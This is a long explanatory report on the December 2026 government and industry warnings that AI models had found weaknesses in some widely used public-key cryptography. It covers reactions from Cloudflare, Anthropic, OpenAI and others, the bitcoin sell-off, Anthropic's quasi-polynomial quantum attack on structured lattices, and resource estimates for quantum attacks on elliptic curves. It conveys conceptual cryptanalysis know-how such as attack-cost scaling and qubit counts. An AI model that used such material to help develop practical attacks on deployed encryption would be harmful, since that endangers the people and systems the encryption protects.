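The NSA's press release described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day the agency joined ONCD and CISA in finding no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the NSA endorsed both statements, a disagreement between agencies can't explain the difference.

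Some reporters made it look sharper by combining the two texts. Otto, for example, quotes the reassurance from the three-agency statement and then the "significant threat" from "the release", without explaining that these are separate documents. Geller (2026) opens *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* by reporting a government warning that AI models are coming nearer to "cracking the encryption that underpins all of modern life", although the agencies had written only of discoveries that affect "some" cryptography.

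The two assessments also cover different things. The NSA judged the AI discoveries together with "the existing concerns about quantum computing", while the three agencies judged recent AI advances alone. The NSA's sentence could be true even if the AI discoveries were minor, because the agency already considered the quantum threat very serious. In its October release, the NSA quoted Stern as calling that threat "existential", a stronger word than "significant".

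The NSA's view of present-day cryptography changed during the autumn. On its October resource page, the NSA wrote that "traditional encryption protects networks from adversaries today" and that the danger would come from a future quantum computer. In December it called the AI discoveries themselves a threat to systems now in use. Its choice of replacement algorithms stayed the same.

Audience and time horizon explain much of the remaining difference. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he is not worried that somebody might read an Amazon purchase history 75 years from now. An attack that costs too much for anyone today but becomes affordable in 2046 is no immediate threat. But if an adversary recorded a message in 2026 that had to stay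 secret until 2101, the attack would expose it for the last 55 of those years.

The NSA's warning also extended beyond its own clients. It wrote in the same release that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography, and the three agencies asked all of industry to upgrade. The advice to both the military and the public is to speed up migration, though the public has less to lose from a delay.

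The word "widespread" matters more. An attack can fail to be "immediate and widespread" because it isn't ready yet, or because it works today but few people can afford it. Valsorda suggests the second: an attack that is barely practical, takes time to run and is within reach of few organizations. A foreign intelligence service that could break one key a month at great expense would choose a defense ministry or a supplier of military radios over a customer's bank session. This would reconcile the two assessments, because the same attack would be a serious threat to national security systems and a remote one to nearly everybody else.

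This reading depends heavily on the word "and". People who draft official statements often pair adjectives without intending such a precise meaning, and British officials left out "widespread". Tsai quotes a report in The Register that they confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use and said there was "no immediate threat". If they know what the Americans know, and their statement covered governments as well as the public, no attack is practical today even for a rich state, but how much they know is not public.

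Their advice fits the calmer reading. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies joined the American call for faster adoption. But according to Hurst, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept the timetable it published in 2025, under which organizations with high-value data, critical systems or complex dependencies should finish their most important work by January 1, 2031. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a statement quoted by Otto that such organizations should speed up, but that a "measured approach" was still right "for most users and systems". The NCSC would find it hard to justify giving critical systems another four years if it believed a hostile government could already break them.

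No American official has publicly explained how the two assessments fit together. CyberScoop, where Otto is editor-in-chief, asked the NSA for further comment, but its report includes no reply. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", so the agency probably had more in mind than a routine reminder. Hurst prefers a simpler explanation, that AI is getting better at mathematics and the federal government knows how long it takes to change its own systems. On that view, officials could sincerely believe that no attack is imminent and still think operators have to start now.

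## How the companies described the urgency, and how it was received

The eight companies did not explain the urgency in their joint statement, but people at some of them gave a few reasons over the next few days. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, gave the most alarming account, though Cloudflare had only heard about the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies that had found them, waited until Saturday to describe them and were much calmer.

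### Matthew Prince on X

Cloudflare posted the joint statement on X at 10:23 pm Washington time on December 2, and Prince quoted it at 10:25. These times are encoded in the ID numbers of the posts, which Torpey (2026) links to in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*. Prince's comment began, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing on something that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. He said moving encrypted systems to post-quantum standards was urgent and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards.

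Another user asked what was affected. At 10:41 Prince replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." This was advice about what to assume, not a disclosure that both had been broken. Someone who knew that only elliptic curves were affected might give the same advice to avoid singling them out, and so might someone whose briefers had named no algorithm.

He was less careful when a user asked whether anyone had cracked 2048-bit RSA. He replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the reply. He may have meant that the withheld findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, or only that worse things can happen to a person, so the reply is weak evidence about the findings.

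By 11:30 pm someone was asking whether to turn all their money into cash. Prince said no, because he expected traditional banks to be fine. He advised against gold bars because "they're heavy and awkward", and added that he held no cryptocurrency. At 1:52 am he posted a softer summary. He wrote that the best advice was to follow the NSA's guidelines, and that "we're not doomed", since the researchers had been responsible and there was time "before any potential techniques are released". He still warned that this was "no longer a drill".

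His remark about techniques, the most informative thing he wrote that night, suggests that he expected some method of attack to become public eventually and thought defenders could do useful work before then. The word "potential" leaves open whether a finished method existed.

Prince had expressed similar views before the government's warning. In an interview on Tuesday, December 1, reported in *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026), he said that history books might record the whole migration as preparation for "post-AI cryptography". He expected AI to make some hard mathematical problems much easier and had a "hunch" that more was coming. He said the breakthroughs AI companies had announced so far were "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption. Anyone who did discover such a result, he said, would have to review it carefully and share it with "critical parties" before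 publishing.

That is a fair description of what the public learned a day later. Prince may already have known about the findings and described something under way as hypothetical because he wasn't yet free to mention it. He may equally have guessed well and been briefed afterward. The date of his briefing isn't public, so his change of tone between Tuesday and Wednesday is consistent with either explanation.

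Prince's account has obvious limits as evidence. Cloudflare did not make the discoveries, a person at a briefing knows only what the briefers chose to tell, and his company sells post-quantum protection. But at 7:13 the next morning, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would be fully post-quantum in 2027 rather than 2029, because AI-accelerated research had made the move more urgent. A company doesn't rewrite an engineering plan of that size in nine hours, and Sabin and Olson had reported overnight that an announcement was coming. Cloudflare had evidently decided to spend the money before Prince started posting, and that decision is better evidence of the company's beliefs than the wording of his posts.

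Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, endorsed a narrower message than Prince's. Torpey reports that Knecht shared a post by Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, and called it the right takeaway. Ptacek had written that the cryptographers he talks to were taking the warnings "deadly seriously", in the sense that the timetable for the transition had abruptly changed. This does not imply that anyone has broken RSA or elliptic curves. Knecht's post came 17 minutes after Prince's advice about the two systems, judging by its ID number.

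### The other signatories

Google's first remark was mild, and the company could have made it in any year of the past decade. On the morning of December 3, Adkins (2026) wrote in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* that Google had long considered organizations safer the sooner they switched, and had championed the transition since 2015.

In a longer post for business customers, which the site IPv6.net republished as *Moving to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Google gave AI as a reason for the hurry, which the eight companies had not done in their joint statement. Google wrote that "there is no immediate crisis", but that "recent progress in human and agentic cryptanalysis", meaning the breaking of ciphers by people and AI agents, made practical defenses necessary. It recommended hybrids, regular replacement of keys, and systems whose algorithms are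 easy to change. It told customers to move quickly, start with the most critical areas and expect the whole job to take years.

Google's "no immediate crisis" and Prince's "no longer a drill" can both be true if the danger is real but not imminent. Google was addressing customers who might switch something off in a panic, and Prince was addressing people he feared would do nothing.

Other signatories changed their plans. On December 8, *Tech giants accelerate post-quantum cryptography rollouts* (Irei, 2026) listed Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had moved up their deadlines amid fears of AI-driven cryptanalysis. *Microsoft Accelerates 2029 Quantum-Safe Push* (Anderson, 2026) had also linked Microsoft's faster schedule to the federal warnings.

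Amazon, Apple and Oracle are missing from Irei's list. They may still have made statements or changes, but no explanation from any of the three drew nearly as much attention as Prince's or the AI companies'. It isn't public whether they had received a briefing or relied on the government's advice when they signed. Their signatures show little beyond a willingness to support faster migration.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5

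In a joint statement on Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). The companies confirmed that these were the discoveries the government had referred to on December 2.

The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics" and "have always existed". A weakness of that kind is present in every correct implementation, unlike a programming error. Others could also have found it, and the companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

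The companies wrote that the findings do not affect the NIST PQC standards, because those standards rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. The standards replace public-key algorithms and leave ciphers such as AES in place, so a move to PQC would not fix a weakness in AES. The withheld findings therefore most likely concern RSA, elliptic curves or a close relative, though the companies did not say which.

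They also wrote that the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, a question the agencies had left open on Wednesday.

Finally, the companies said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The three agencies had denied an "immediate and widespread threat". Without "widespread", the companies' wording also rules out an attack that is ready but rare, though "to the public" leaves room for one that worries an intelligence agency. But the two companies had just spent days agreeing on wording with the government and might have chosen a phrase for its sound, so a reader can't tell which words they weighed.

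In the rest of the statement, the companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and stressed the need to move responsibly and quickly. They explained that they test models for cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time. They have restricted access to the findings and do not intend to publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

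The word "separately" deserves more attention than it got, because the sentence could mean that researchers at both companies found the same weakness or that they found different ones. If they found the same weakness, each result makes the other more credible, and a third laboratory with a comparable model would probably find it too. If they found different weaknesses, the results confirm each other less, but the old algorithms have more than one problem.

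The two AI companies' statement is calm and exact compared with Prince's posts. Prince opened with a command and left his readers to imagine the rest, while the companies described what had happened and then listed several things that had not. Unlike Prince, who named RSA and elliptic curves, they did not name any algorithms. Their account should carry more weight on the substance, since they have the results and he had a description. But they also had more reason to sound reassuring, because their own models had caused the trouble, the government was helping to decide what they could disclose, and by Saturday the alarm had lasted three days. Their plans are more urgent than their tone suggests. Both companies are moving their own systems to PQC by the first half of 2027, a move they had previously scheduled for several years out.

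The statement also makes the eight signatures of December 2 weaker evidence of independent agreement. At least two of the signatories were endorsing a warning based on their own discoveries, and a third had heard about those discoveries in a briefing. Most of what is known about the findings comes from two research groups and the government officials they told.

Google may have been one of the discoverers. On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent" Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. These private conversations had been going on since the summer. VandeHei also reported that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may help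 explain why they were still releasing a two-sentence endorsement late that night.

According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could if they "threw enough compute at it". This could mean that they have a method of attack that would work with enough computers, and the obstacle is the cost of running them. It could also mean that they think their models would find a method if they spent enough computing time on research, in which case the attack doesn't exist yet. VandeHei names no source for the belief, and the December 5 statement mentions weaknesses already found but doesn't make clear which interpretation is correct.

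The testimony shows that people with access to the findings, or to a briefing on them, took them seriously enough to change costly plans. It doesn't include how many bits of security the affected algorithms lost, and without that number outsiders can't estimate how much computation an attack would take. Prince, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have said nothing in public that distinguishes a modest loss from a catastrophic one, except for the assurance that there is no immediate threat, which makes a catastrophic loss unlikely.

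### Objections and calls for calm

Prince's posts reached an already nervous audience. The previous week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), rumors had spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes and somebody had a fast general method, that method would threaten the post-quantum replacements as well as RSA. Nolan describes another rumor, which Elon Musk helped spread, that an AI company had cracked the encryption behind online banking.

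Many people on X objected to how Prince had spoken. The headline of Landymore (2026), *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*, comes from an accusation by Paul Tassi, a *Forbes* contributor. Another user told Prince that nobody would act without "actual evidence" and that fear-mongering didn't help. Landymore accepts that publishing too many details would be irresponsible but thinks sharing sensational warnings without them is no less reckless. Oreskovic reports a more specific complaint, that Prince's tone didn't match the agencies' assurance that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

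The complaint about tone is fair, since readers told "Do not underestimate it" have too little information to judge how serious it is. The demand for evidence is harder to satisfy, because the most convincing proof would be a working attack, which someone told about the findings in confidence could not post on X.

Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian summarizes his LinkedIn post as saying that migration is a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. A company that accepts this would fund the work and begin its inventory this month, but it wouldn't take its payment system offline over the weekend to replace the certificates. Experts who spoke to Geller largely agreed. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

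Soghoian was more worried about the panic than about the posts. A rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. In the late 1990s, programmers had years to plan and test the Y2K fixes for software that stored years as two digits. A panicked move to PQC would skip that planning and testing.

Specialists in post-quantum cryptography happened to be meeting in Amsterdam on December 3, and the organizers added a panel at short notice. "Don't panic. Build a plan. Execute the plan," said Zygmunt Lozinski, an IBM expert on quantum-safe networks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *'Don't panic'* (2026). He also told the audience to pay attention when several of the world's leading cybersecurity agencies call for action at the same time. IBM sells this kind of work, so its experts were likely to recommend action.

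Then a speaker asked whose organizations had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. No one raised a hand. The audience had traveled to a conference on post-quantum cryptography, and most organizations are presumably less prepared than theirs. The calls for calm would be easier to follow if organizations had such plans.

Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimated that migration would cost a total of 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. He called it "a silent upgrade", and it is hard to justify to a board because nothing visibly improves. Alejandro Montblanch, who directs quantum security at HSBC, said the bank was already carrying out the measures the NSA recommends and saw the warning as an opportunity to go faster.

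The US government joined the calls for calm on December 5. "The world is not ending," an unnamed American official told Caputo and colleagues, adding that nobody was draining bank accounts and that people did not need to hoard food. The White House circulated the Anthropic and OpenAI statement on X alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton wrote about responsible conduct and cooperation between the companies and the government. The passages Caputo and colleagues quote contain nothing about the weaknesses.

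The official was probably better informed than Joyce or the Amsterdam panel. Joyce no longer works for the NSA, and Soghoian warns that remarks by outsiders may or may not draw on non-public information. Joyce and the panel don't claim to know how strong the attack is. Their calls for calm are mainly judgments about how to read official texts and run a large technical project, and they have plenty of experience with both.

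### The markets

Bitcoin, whose owners authorize payments with elliptic-curve signatures, fell more than most other major cryptocurrencies. Torpey, citing The Block, reports that its price fell from about $59,300 soon after Prince posted to a low of roughly $50,900 on Thursday morning, December 3. The 14% drop took it to its lowest level since August 2024. Landymore gives a price of around $52,000 and a fall of nearly 12% on Thursday. Reuters estimated that the whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours.

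Shares in security companies, by contrast, rose. Cloudflare's gained 15% on December 3, according to Landymore, and Caputo and colleagues report that cybersecurity stocks in general soared that week. Critics were understandably suspicious, because Prince had frightened people about a problem his company helps to solve and its shares had risen the same day. His posts may not have caused much of the rise, though, since Cloudflare had also announced its new deadline that morning and the government had just told all of industry to buy roughly what Cloudflare sells.

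The eight companies' endorsement was only part of the reason bitcoin fell. Traders were also reacting to the NSA's warning and the agencies' statement, and many had bought with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, exchanges forcibly sell these traders' holdings, which lowers the price further and triggers more forced sales. The Block counted more than $2 billion of these liquidations, so the price probably fell further than the change in investors' beliefs alone would have caused.

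Prices reflect investors' fears, and most investors had read the same posts and advisories as everyone else. Torpey found no public evidence of a practical way to break bitcoin's cryptography, and no confirmation that the withheld findings concern elliptic curves. If the findings affect only RSA, bitcoin's signatures were safe from them throughout the crash.

During the sell-off, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since around 2010 each sent 50 bitcoin, worth more than $2.5 million, to new addresses that keep their public keys hidden. An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography requires the public key, which these addresses reveal only when the owner spends the coins. The owners may have been protecting themselves against the attack under discussion, or they may have planned the move for months.

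## Published research: the lattice papers and the quantum estimates

The companies issued the joint statement two days after Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, and eight months after Google and a company called Oratomic published new estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography. Readers could easily mistake either for its cause, and some of the coverage encouraged this. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, presented the lattice papers and the companies' call to migrate as one story. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, treated the two events separately but described the NSA's warning as being about quantum computers, although the agency had also pointed to AI companies' discoveries.

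Neither body of research contains the withheld findings, which remain unpublished. Both bear on whether the companies gave good advice.

### Grids of points, with and without structure

Learning with errors, the problem of solving noisy equations that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, can also be described as finding the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the secret number is x = 3 and we use remainders modulo 17, so 4x is 12 and 9x is 10. An attacker sees the answers 13 and 11, each wrong by one. If the attacker plots (4x, 9x) for all 17 possible values of x, the points form a slanted grid, or lattice. The lattice point nearest to (13, 11) is (12, 10), which corresponds to x = 3. This point is easy to find in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to find the nearest point in the hundreds of dimensions that ML-KEM uses.

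Anyone who could solve randomly chosen instances of the problem could also solve the hardest instances of certain other lattice problems, as *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) explains. Cryptographers trust the problem because of this unusual property, which makes a random key unlikely to be weak.

Plain learning with errors needs a large table of random coefficients, which makes the keys large. ML-KEM generates most of the table from a small part of it. In a four-number example, each new row shifts the previous one a place to the right and moves its last number to the front with the sign changed. If the first row is 1, 2, 3, 4, the next three are −4, 1, 2, 3; −3, −4, 1, 2; and −2, −3, −4, 1, so four numbers determine all sixteen entries. ML-KEM's rows have 256 entries, so 256 numbers determine 65,536.

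Mathematicians call this arrangement a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, and the length of the row, n, is its degree. The number of blocks in the secret is the rank, k. ML-KEM-512 has two blocks of 256, ML-KEM-768 has three and ML-KEM-1024 has four. This structure makes public keys much smaller. FrodoKEM, a scheme without it, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512.

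The drawback is that the lattice has a symmetry. Shifting the coordinates of a grid point in this way, block by block, gives another grid point, which an attacker might be able to exploit. Until November, the case for the quantum security of such lattices was that nobody had done so. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture*, from August 2026, says that decades of work had produced no quantum algorithm that "meaningfully beats classical lattice methods". Three months later, Anthropic published one that does, provided the lattice is large enough and has the right structure.

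### The attack Anthropic published

Anthropic shared its results on November 16 with several of the outside cryptographers who make up CIRG, and published them on November 30. The main paper's title became public before the paper did. Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist, writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had received a briefing, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anyone can compute the hash of a guess, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to try plausible titles until one matched. Aaronson therefore based his first verdict on the title alone.

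The title begins *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, and "quasi-polynomial" describes how the cost of an attack grows with the size of the problem. Before, the best attacks were thought to grow exponentially, so that doubling n roughly doubled the number of bits of security. An attack that takes n^(log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, grows much more slowly:

| Degree n | Exponential attack, 2^n steps | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(log n) steps |
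|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^100 |

A designer who lengthened the rows to resist the second kind of attack would gain fewer than twenty bits of security with each doubling. Aaronson was referring to this slow growth when he wrote, before the release, that the structured problems behind the new standards "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". Theorists call a problem hard when the work needed to solve it grows fast enough as the problem gets larger, however much work any particular size takes.

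The table and Aaronson's first verdict both leave out the rank. CIRG gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in the number of blocks. At n = 256 this is 2^(64 × poly(k)), so the running time in practice depends on how large poly(k) is. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the update that Aaronson added once he had the paper. In it, Aaronson called the dependence on rank the most important new information and wrote that the effect on encryption might depend "strongly" on whether someone can improve it.

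Anthropic also reported unsuccessful searches for attacks. According to CIRG, the company found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of unstructured systems, and CIRG considers all this meaningful evidence for them. But a failed search is only as informative as the effort behind it, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each.

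In a footnote, CIRG mentions a separate advance that has had much less attention, a set of attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. They are only "slightly" faster than exponential, and CIRG doesn't suggest that they endanger any standard. Still, AI research has now produced two theoretical setbacks for structured lattices in a short time.

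### The cost against ML-KEM and ML-DSA

CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need against the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Even with assumptions that favor the attacker, the estimate is far above 2^1000. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would still be under 2^400. CIRG calls the scale "galactic", and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes run times longer than the life of the galaxy.

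The older attacks require much less computation than the one in Anthropic's paper, even for an attacker with a perfect quantum computer, although they too are far from feasible. NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes on the order of 2^128 guesses.

The reason is that ML-KEM's designers made it stronger by adding blocks, while keeping each block at 256 entries. *Structured lattices and their applications to security* (2026) presents this as an advantage of the module design, since security can rise while the underlying ring stays the same. The choice also happens to help against the new attack, which improves relative to other attacks only as the blocks get longer and needs more computation with each added block. CIRG's advice to use the highest security level an application can support is consistent with this, because a higher level of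 ML-KEM has more blocks.

FN-DSA, a third lattice scheme that NIST selected for signatures, fares worse because its larger version lengthens the blocks, from 512 entries to 1,024. By the table's formula, all else equal, that step raises the number of bits by less than a quarter. A designer who assumed exponential growth would have expected the number to double. Ryan, who lists FN-DSA among the schemes potentially involved, thinks cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all three, although the result breaks none of them. He adds that the size of the modulus and of the errors also affects whether an attack succeeds, and that Anthropic describes its attacks as impractical for the parameters of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

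CIRG's figure of more than 2^1000 at n = 256 implies, roughly, that poly(k) multiplies the exponent by at least 16 for the smallest versions. If somebody reduced that multiplier to 2, the attack would take about 2^128 quantum operations and would still be hopeless. At 1, it would take about 2^64, and cryptographers would have to start looking for another standard. This arithmetic is crude because it ignores the smaller factors, but it shows that the safety margin is in poly(k), which researchers had been studying for two weeks when CIRG published its assessment.

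Opinions differ on how likely such an improvement is. According to a BBC report quoted second-hand in Tsai's post, Anthropic said that nobody could extend the method into a practical threat. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect a better version of the attack soon, but leaves open whether that version would make the actual standards easier to break. Aaronson remarked that large constants "can be and very often are improved". The cautious view seems right, since new kinds of attack usually start out impractical, and Reuters reported that the result had lowered Anthropic's own "long-term confidence" in two major standards.

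In *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, Constantin (2026) also reports that Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the work won't threaten today's encryption. Kobeissi and Kalai can both be right, because a result can matter a great deal to theory without affecting the encryption people use now.

### How outsiders can check it

Anthropic released its four papers with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The theorems are therefore correct as written in Lean, but a reader still has to compare each one with the corresponding sentence in the paper. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the Lean proofs don't establish every published claim, and links to a file in Anthropic's repository on the differences between the Lean theorems and the papers' claims.

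The same issue had come up in July, when Anthropic announced two earlier attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack AES with some of its scrambling rounds removed. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easier to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and watch it recover keys and sign messages. A modest speed-up such as the AES result can't be demonstrated this way. Lean can help there, but the post warns that the proofs are "highly sensitive to how you’ve formulated the theorem statement".

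The November attack is at the far end of this scale because nobody owns a machine that could run it. The Lean proof settles whether the algorithm works in principle, but not how much computation it would need against ML-KEM. The only estimate of that is CIRG's, which applies to the best version its members and their AI models could construct. Someone may construct a better one, but the estimate has a margin of several hundred bits, so it could be badly wrong and still support the same conclusion.

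### Why the companies recommended lattices anyway

Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that the withheld findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. If so, it is less odd that Anthropic endorsed the lattice standards so soon after its own attack.

Evidence beyond the companies' own statements also suggests that the lattice papers were not the discovery behind the warning. The agencies were describing private disclosures, and by December 2 the lattice papers had been public for two days. The agencies' phrase "currently in use" does not rule out lattices, since ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. Constantin reported on November 30 that a US government source had told *New Scientist* that Anthropic's work was theoretical, which is an odd way to describe a discovery that prompted a national warning. Soghoian also separates the lattice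 papers from that discovery, and reads NIST's expression of confidence on December 3 as a comment on the published lattice research only.

The recommendation also makes sense without the withheld findings. Organizations have to choose between algorithms that a known quantum method would break and algorithms that no known method comes close to breaking. CIRG recommended continuing the transition because a delay would prolong reliance on systems that an attacker could break with "far fewer quantum resources" than the new attack needs.

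A practical lattice attack in 2046 would expose any ML-KEM sessions recorded today. A hybrid with an elliptic curve would be little help if the attacker also had a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm. Aaronson had worried about this for years. He recalls asking people "why dance on the ledge?" when they could accept larger keys and avoid the extra structure, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him. CIRG wants NIST to standardize more systems with different designs, even if that means some loss of efficiency.

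That advice is for standards bodies, which will need years to act on it. Ryan advised organizations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data than the new attack.

### Two estimates for a quantum attack on elliptic curves

Estimates from spring 2026 quantify CIRG's "far fewer". Around the beginning of April, Google's quantum researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography in minutes. On the same day Oratomic, with researchers from Caltech and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that about 10,000 qubits made from single atoms would be enough to break P-256. Ivezic (2026), in *Cloudflare Joins Google*, reports both figures and notes that Oratomic built directly on Google's circuits. A mistake in those circuits would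 affect both estimates, so they support each other less than they seem to.

A circuit here is the full list of operations that carries out Shor's algorithm. Researchers first count how many reliable, or "logical", qubits the circuit needs. No physical qubit is reliable, so each logical qubit has its information spread across a group of physical qubits, with constant checks for errors. Researchers then work out how many physical qubits each group needs.

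The second step accounts for much of the difference between Google's half a million physical qubits and Oratomic's 10,000. On a superconducting chip, a qubit typically interacts only with its neighbors. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* gives an overhead of roughly 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit for noisy machines of that kind. Laser beams can move an atom next to any other in the machine, which permits much denser error-correcting codes, and Oratomic needs only three or four atoms per logical qubit. At that ratio, its machine would have about 2,500 to 3,300 logical qubits. With an overhead of 1,000, Google's machine would have only 500, fewer than the 512 bits needed to write down one point on a 256-bit curve, so Google must have assumed a lower overhead.

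Arrays of atoms are slower, however. A round of error checking takes about a microsecond on a superconducting chip and, with current techniques, roughly a millisecond on an array of atoms. A calculation that takes ten minutes on the chip would take about a week on the array, and longer still with fewer qubits to share the work. A week per key would be too slow for reading ordinary web traffic, but fast enough to forge a signature from a company whose software updates reach millions of devices.

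The estimates depend on assumptions about hardware as much as on the circuit. Google's Craig Gidney published those assumptions in full in an earlier estimate, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). He assumed one error in every thousand operations and one round of error checking per microsecond, and estimated a run time of less than a week. Marcel Tiepelt cited that paper on April 2 in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a thread on NIST's post-quantum mailing list. He found Google's new numbers "not so surprising" in comparison, because they were of the same magnitude. Together the two estimates suggest that elliptic curves would be broken before RSA, because their shorter keys mean less work for a quantum computer.

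These figures explain the puzzle of Anthropic's two announcements better than any statement does. Half a million qubits, each going through one operation per microsecond for ten minutes, perform about 2^48 operations. The lattice attack needs more than 2^1000. The two counts use slightly different units, but that difference is far too small to account for the gap.

### Google's proof and what it covers

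Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of its improved circuit, because the circuit would have helped anyone who later built a suitable machine. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Elliptic curves offer a simple example. Alice has published the point kG and wants to convince Bob that she knows k without revealing it. She picks a random number r and sends him rG. Bob then asks for either r or r + k. He multiplies G by the number she sends and checks that the result equals rG or rG + kG, respectively. If Alice doesn't know k, she can prepare for one question but not both, so Bob catches her half the time. After twenty rounds with a new r each time, her chance of never being caught is about one in a million. Bob learns nothing about k, because each number he sees is random on its own.

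Google's proof works on the same principle, though its secret was a circuit instead of a number and the method is much more complicated. Skeptics can verify that Google has such a circuit without having to trust the company. They can't do this for the withheld findings, because no proof of any kind is public.

The proof covers only the circuit. The step from the circuit to half a million physical qubits and a run time of minutes depends on how well future chips will work, which nobody can prove. Outsiders can redo that arithmetic with their own assumptions, but because the circuit is hidden, they can't search it for further savings as they could with Gidney's. Both estimates apply only to Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer, so they don't show whether someone has found a classical attack on the same curves.

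### The distance to a real machine

Willow, the superconducting chip that Google announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Google's estimate allows for nearly five thousand times as many. The gap in numbers is smaller for atoms. In 2025 a group at Caltech reported an array of about 6,100, more than half of Oratomic's total. The group had shown that it could hold the atoms and keep their quantum states intact, but running a long, error-corrected calculation on thousands of them is much harder.

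Recht (2026) is skeptical in *Cryptopocalypse*, writing that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with a quantum computer, and that 32 years after Shor's discovery "we’re still using RSA". Some teams have reported factoring larger numbers, but usually with shortcuts that depend on knowing the answer in advance, so his point largely stands. It is weaker as a forecast, because Shor's algorithm needs long calculations with almost no errors. Until error correction works well, even small numbers are out of reach. Once it works, factoring bigger numbers mostly requires more of the same hardware. Factoring records could therefore stay near 15 for years and then rise quickly, with little warning to anyone watching only the records.

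Michael Osborne, the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, said that attacks on a few high-value targets could come as early as 2029. Google and Cloudflare adopted that year as their migration deadline. In the mailing-list thread, a participant named Simon asked how much time Google expected between its deadline and the first real attack, and noted that Google's paper doesn't really discuss this.

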